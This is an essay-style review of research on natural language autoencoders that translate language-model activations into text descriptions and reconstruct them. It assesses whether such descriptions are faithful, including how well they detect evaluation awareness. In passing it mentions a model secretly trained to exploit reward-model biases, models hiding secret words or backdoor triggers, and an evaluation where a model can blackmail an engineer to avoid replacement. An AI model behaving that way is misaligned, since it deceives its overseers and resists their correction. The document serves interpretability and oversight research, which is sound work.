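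The words "sorry" and "unfortunately" may be enough for the reconstructor to produce a vector in the right region of the space. If we replace the claim about softening bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score changes only as much as the new wording moves the reconstructed vector, regardless of which claim is true.

An intervention can test such a claim. Šekrst and Geld cite earlier work in which Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found a component that seemed to represent Texas, and when they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the component had played no part in choosing the state, the answer should have stayed the same.

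Šekrst and Geld accept that editing a description can change a model's behaviour, as when "mouse" replaced "rabbit" in the couplet. But they argue that this shows only that the word leads the reconstructor to a region that affects the output, not that the activation plays the role described. Their paper establishes that a false description could score well, but it contains no new experiments and so doesn't show how often this happens.

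The most important case is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each of Opus 4.6's responses, and counted a response as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. Two of 50 real coding sessions met this criterion, and both were about designing tests. More than 5 percent of responses met it on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested.

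They then tried to change the model's awareness. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. Steering towards awareness raised it, and steering away lowered it.

Šekrst and Geld object that these results show only that some part of the activation tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. That part could represent artificial wording or a benchmark's format rather than a belief about being tested. The objection is reasonable for the rewritten prompts, since rewriting also changes the format. It is less convincing for steering, because the steering vectors came from comparing a prompt stating that the model was being tested with a matched prompt that didn't. The descriptions therefore seem to depend on the idea of testing itself. But this doesn't show that every mention of a test in an ordinary description reflects what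 the model believes.

Sometimes independent evidence is available. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect a problem in the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. Šekrst and Geld point out that a hidden goal or a deliberate deception might leave no such evidence, and people most want a verbalizer for these cases.

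### Testing for hidden codes

The verbalizer and the reconstructor could share a private code that looks like ordinary text. Suppose both used "however" to stand for "this is Python code". The reconstructor would recover that information from the description, but a reader would see an ordinary "however". Rewording the description should break such a code.

In Anthropic's tests, paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE slightly. This reduction did not grow during training, which is evidence against a code that develops gradually. Shortening a description to two or three sentences or rewriting it to remove contradictions reduced the FVE substantially. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this, because both changes remove information.

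The effect of removing contradictions nevertheless suggests a difference between the reconstructor and a human reader. If a description names two kings, each as the only subject of the same passage, at least one name is wrong. Both names may still help the reconstructor because they point to the same historical period, but a human reader has to decide which one to believe.

Denamganaï ran a similar test on a publicly released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B, using another language model to rewrite 60 descriptions. Denamganaï measured the damage from each rewrite as the angle between the vectors reconstructed from the original and rewritten descriptions, divided by the angle between the original's vector and one reconstructed from another conversation's description. The median damage was only 0.021, so the reconstructor could use the other model's English nearly as well as the verbalizer's. Denamganaï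 had expected the verbalizer to write in a private dialect.

About 5 percent of the rewrites were exceptions and caused damage above 0.25, but nothing in their text distinguished them from the rest. The rewriting model also came from the same family as the verbalizer, so the test could have missed a code that both inherited from earlier training.

Shuffling the words of a description caused damage of 0.152. Denamganaï takes this as a sign that any private convention must involve word order, but ordinary grammar explains it just as well, since shuffling also destroys the meaning for a human reader. The small size of the damage is more surprising. Much like a sum of word vectors, the reconstruction seems to depend mainly on which words appear and much less on their order.

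### True descriptions and false near-copies

If the reconstructor depends mostly on the choice of words, it may not notice when a single word makes a description false. Denamganaï tested this with descriptions of activations from 40 chatbot conversations. For an activation h and a candidate description c, the score was

S(c) = cos(AR(c), h)

where AR is the reconstructor. The test compared the score of each original description with the scores of up to eight alternatives. Some alternatives described other conversations. Others were near-copies in which a language model had changed one claim, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright" in a description of a question about trademark compliance. A separate set had one word swapped mechanically, with no attempt to make a claim false.

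| Alternative | How often the original scored higher | Average increase in the reconstruction's error |
|---|---|---|
| Description of another conversation | 100% | 23.86° |
| Near-copy with one claim changed | 60% | 0.06° |
| Near-copy with one word swapped mechanically | 48–51% | 0.05–0.24° |

The original description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, so the descriptions identify their activations very well. It won only 60 percent of comparisons with near-copies that had one claim changed, where guessing would win half. This second result comes from 35 conversations and has a 95 percent interval of 47 to 73 percent, so there may be no real preference for the original.

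Changing a claim moved the reconstruction very little compared with its existing error of about 22 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased the error by an average of 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as changing a claim did. The score therefore tends to be higher for a false description in the original wording than for a true paraphrase.

Denamganaï concludes that the descriptions identify activations but do not distinguish true accounts of them from false ones. Training never compares different descriptions of the same activation, so it does not reward the verbalizer for including details that would rule out a false one.

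The 60 percent is hard to interpret, however, because Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true, and the verbalizers for this model make many false claims. If an original description wrongly mentions trademarks and its near-copy wrongly mentions copyright, neither deserves a higher score, and an ideal judge would choose each about half the time. A fairer test would compare only claims checked against the conversation.

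The cosine may also miss information in the reconstructed vector. Denamganaï trained a small probe on the reconstructor's output to tell original descriptions from versions with cosmetic changes. The probe was right 90 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the cosine. Denamganaï has not yet tried the probe on the near-copies with false claims.

### Whether descriptions go beyond the text

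Part of a description that seems to report on a model may instead summarize the text the model was reading. Denamganaï cites Audrey Anurin's finding that one model's reconstructor can use descriptions written by another model's verbalizer, with a loss equivalent to 20 to 60 percent of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Descriptions that work for two different models are probably mostly about the text, since the models' internal processing may differ.

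*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. Dan Mossing also worked on Anthropic's original paper. Bazzani and Mossing trained verbalizers for Qwen3-8B and tested whether the descriptions contained information that the model couldn't report when asked. The tasks were to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English, estimate the age of a blog's author, and estimate when a book was written.

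For each task, Qwen3-8B answered 32 versions of the question, once after reading the text and once after reading only descriptions of activations from it. On almost every version, it was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text. An ordinary summary of an essay's content probably wouldn't help this much.

But the verbalizer may have produced part of the result itself, as with the word analogies. An activation might encode many small clues, such as missing articles, and the verbalizer might infer from them that the writer's first language is Korean. The description would then be correct without showing that Qwen3-8B had made the same inference while processing the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could make inferences beyond what an activation encodes.

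The same uncertainty affects one of Anthropic's results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had secretly trained to exploit known biases in a reward model, a program that scores responses during training. With a verbalizer, the agent could identify the cause of the model's odd behaviour without seeing the training data. The verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, though, so its weights already contained knowledge of the biases. That knowledge can help an investigation, but the information in a description may have come from the verbalizer's weights as well as from the activation.

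### Making descriptions more accurate

The most obvious remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing trained their verbalizers for 500 rounds in the usual way, then for 50 more in which Claude Opus 4.8 also scored each description's accuracy by comparing its claims with the preceding text and several possible continuations. The extra training made claims about the text substantially more accurate. It left most other abilities unchanged, but the verbalizers became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations.

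Rewarding accuracy throughout training worked less well, because the descriptions became vague, although fewer of their claims were false. For example, one passage was about an event held by a Korean language program, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary verbalizer's description wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The verbalizer trained for accuracy throughout avoided these errors by describing an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", from which a reader learns less about the passage.

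This remedy doesn't cover claims about what the model is doing. Bazzani and Mossing instructed Opus not to reward or penalize claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state. A verbalizer could therefore become more reliable about the text but not about the model's plans or beliefs, and readers might trust it more on both.

Longer training isn't a general solution either. Every ability that Bazzani and Mossing measured improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the verbalizers got worse at identifying a book's period and at mentioning a plausible method behind the model's answer to a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. The verbalizer may drop information about the method because it helps reconstruction less than details of the wording do.

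Denamganaï proposes rewarding the verbalizer for helping someone tell a true description from a false one. A typical training loss for such a comparison is

loss = max(0, γ − S(true) + S(false))

where S is a score for each description and γ is the required gap. If γ is 0.1, the true description scores 0.90 and the false one 0.89, the loss is 0.1 − 0.90 + 0.89 = 0.09. It reaches zero only when the true description is ahead by at least 0.1. With several false descriptions, the highest-scoring one counts.

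This requires knowing which description is true. For claims about a model's intentions, Denamganaï suggests creating the internal state deliberately, for example by steering the model towards a personality while leaving the conversation unchanged. Someone who read only the conversation could only guess at the personality, so a description that reveals it must draw on the activation. A verbalizer that describes these artificial states correctly might still fail on natural ones.

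Šekrst and Geld want people to report the identifying and characterizing parts of a description in separate fields, and to mark every characterization as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. A person could start by editing the characterization to see whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support the characterization. If it changes, the person can use the edit to steer the model, as in the rhyme experiment, and see whether the claim holds.

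They also recommend treating the error rate for claims about the text as a lower bound on the error rate for claims about the model. This may be a sensible precaution, but no evidence establishes that the bound holds. A verbalizer could often get names wrong and still reliably detect that a model expects a reward.

### Omissions, inventions and vague wording

A description can lose content by leaving it out, by replacing it with something false, or by stating it too vaguely. The reconstruction error doesn't show which happened. Suppose an activation is (5, 2), where the first number measures how strongly a passage concerns Korean history and the second measures how formal it is. The average formality of all texts is 1.

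| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Korean history" | (5, 1) | 1 | Formality left out, so the reconstructor uses the average |
| "A Korean royal decree" | (5, 3) | 1 | The decree is invented |
| "Fairly formal Korean history" | (5, 3) | 1 | "Fairly formal" covers a range from 2 to 4 |

Descriptions omit information partly because they are short. Each activation of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, or 57,344 bits at 16 bits per number. Anthropic's descriptions are shorter than 500 tokens, and 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most about 8,600 bits. Much of the precision in the numbers probably doesn't matter, so the real gap is smaller than this comparison suggests.

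How well a verbalizer recovers information also depends on which layer's activations it is given. Other researchers had trained six models to conceal a secret word. Bazzani and Mossing's ordinary verbalizer revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from the layer it had been trained on. Giving a verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once improved its results on these models.

If a description omits a topic, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model wasn't representing it. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, a model can blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that the situation might be a test, yet even the descriptions of activations right next to those remarks didn't mention a test.

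More input can also lead to copying. When Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbalizer activations from 12 consecutive positions, its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary verbalizer. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for this verbalizer. Copying reduces the omissions that FVE measures, but it gives readers only what they could already read in the input.

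Invented claims are easiest to catch when they are about the text. For other claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They found that claims about the text were more likely to be true when they recurred. But neighbouring activations have much in common and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it may make the same mistake repeatedly.

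The loss of precision from vague wording is closest to Drexler's concern. A steering vector for wit can be applied at any strength, while "slightly wittier" covers a range of strengths. A description could give a number instead, but "wit: 0.37" is useful only to someone who knows what that amount of wit looks like. A description that listed all 3,584 numbers in an activation would make the round trip perfect but wouldn't help the reader understand the activation.

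A vector may also hold information that the model can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model trained to misbehave in response to a secret trigger may be unable to state the trigger, even though other methods can detect it. They don't know how often a verbalizer would miss such information. When no phrase is precise enough, examples may help more than a longer description. To understand what a wit strength of 0.37 means, a reader can compare a few texts written at that strength with texts written at 0.2 and 0.5.
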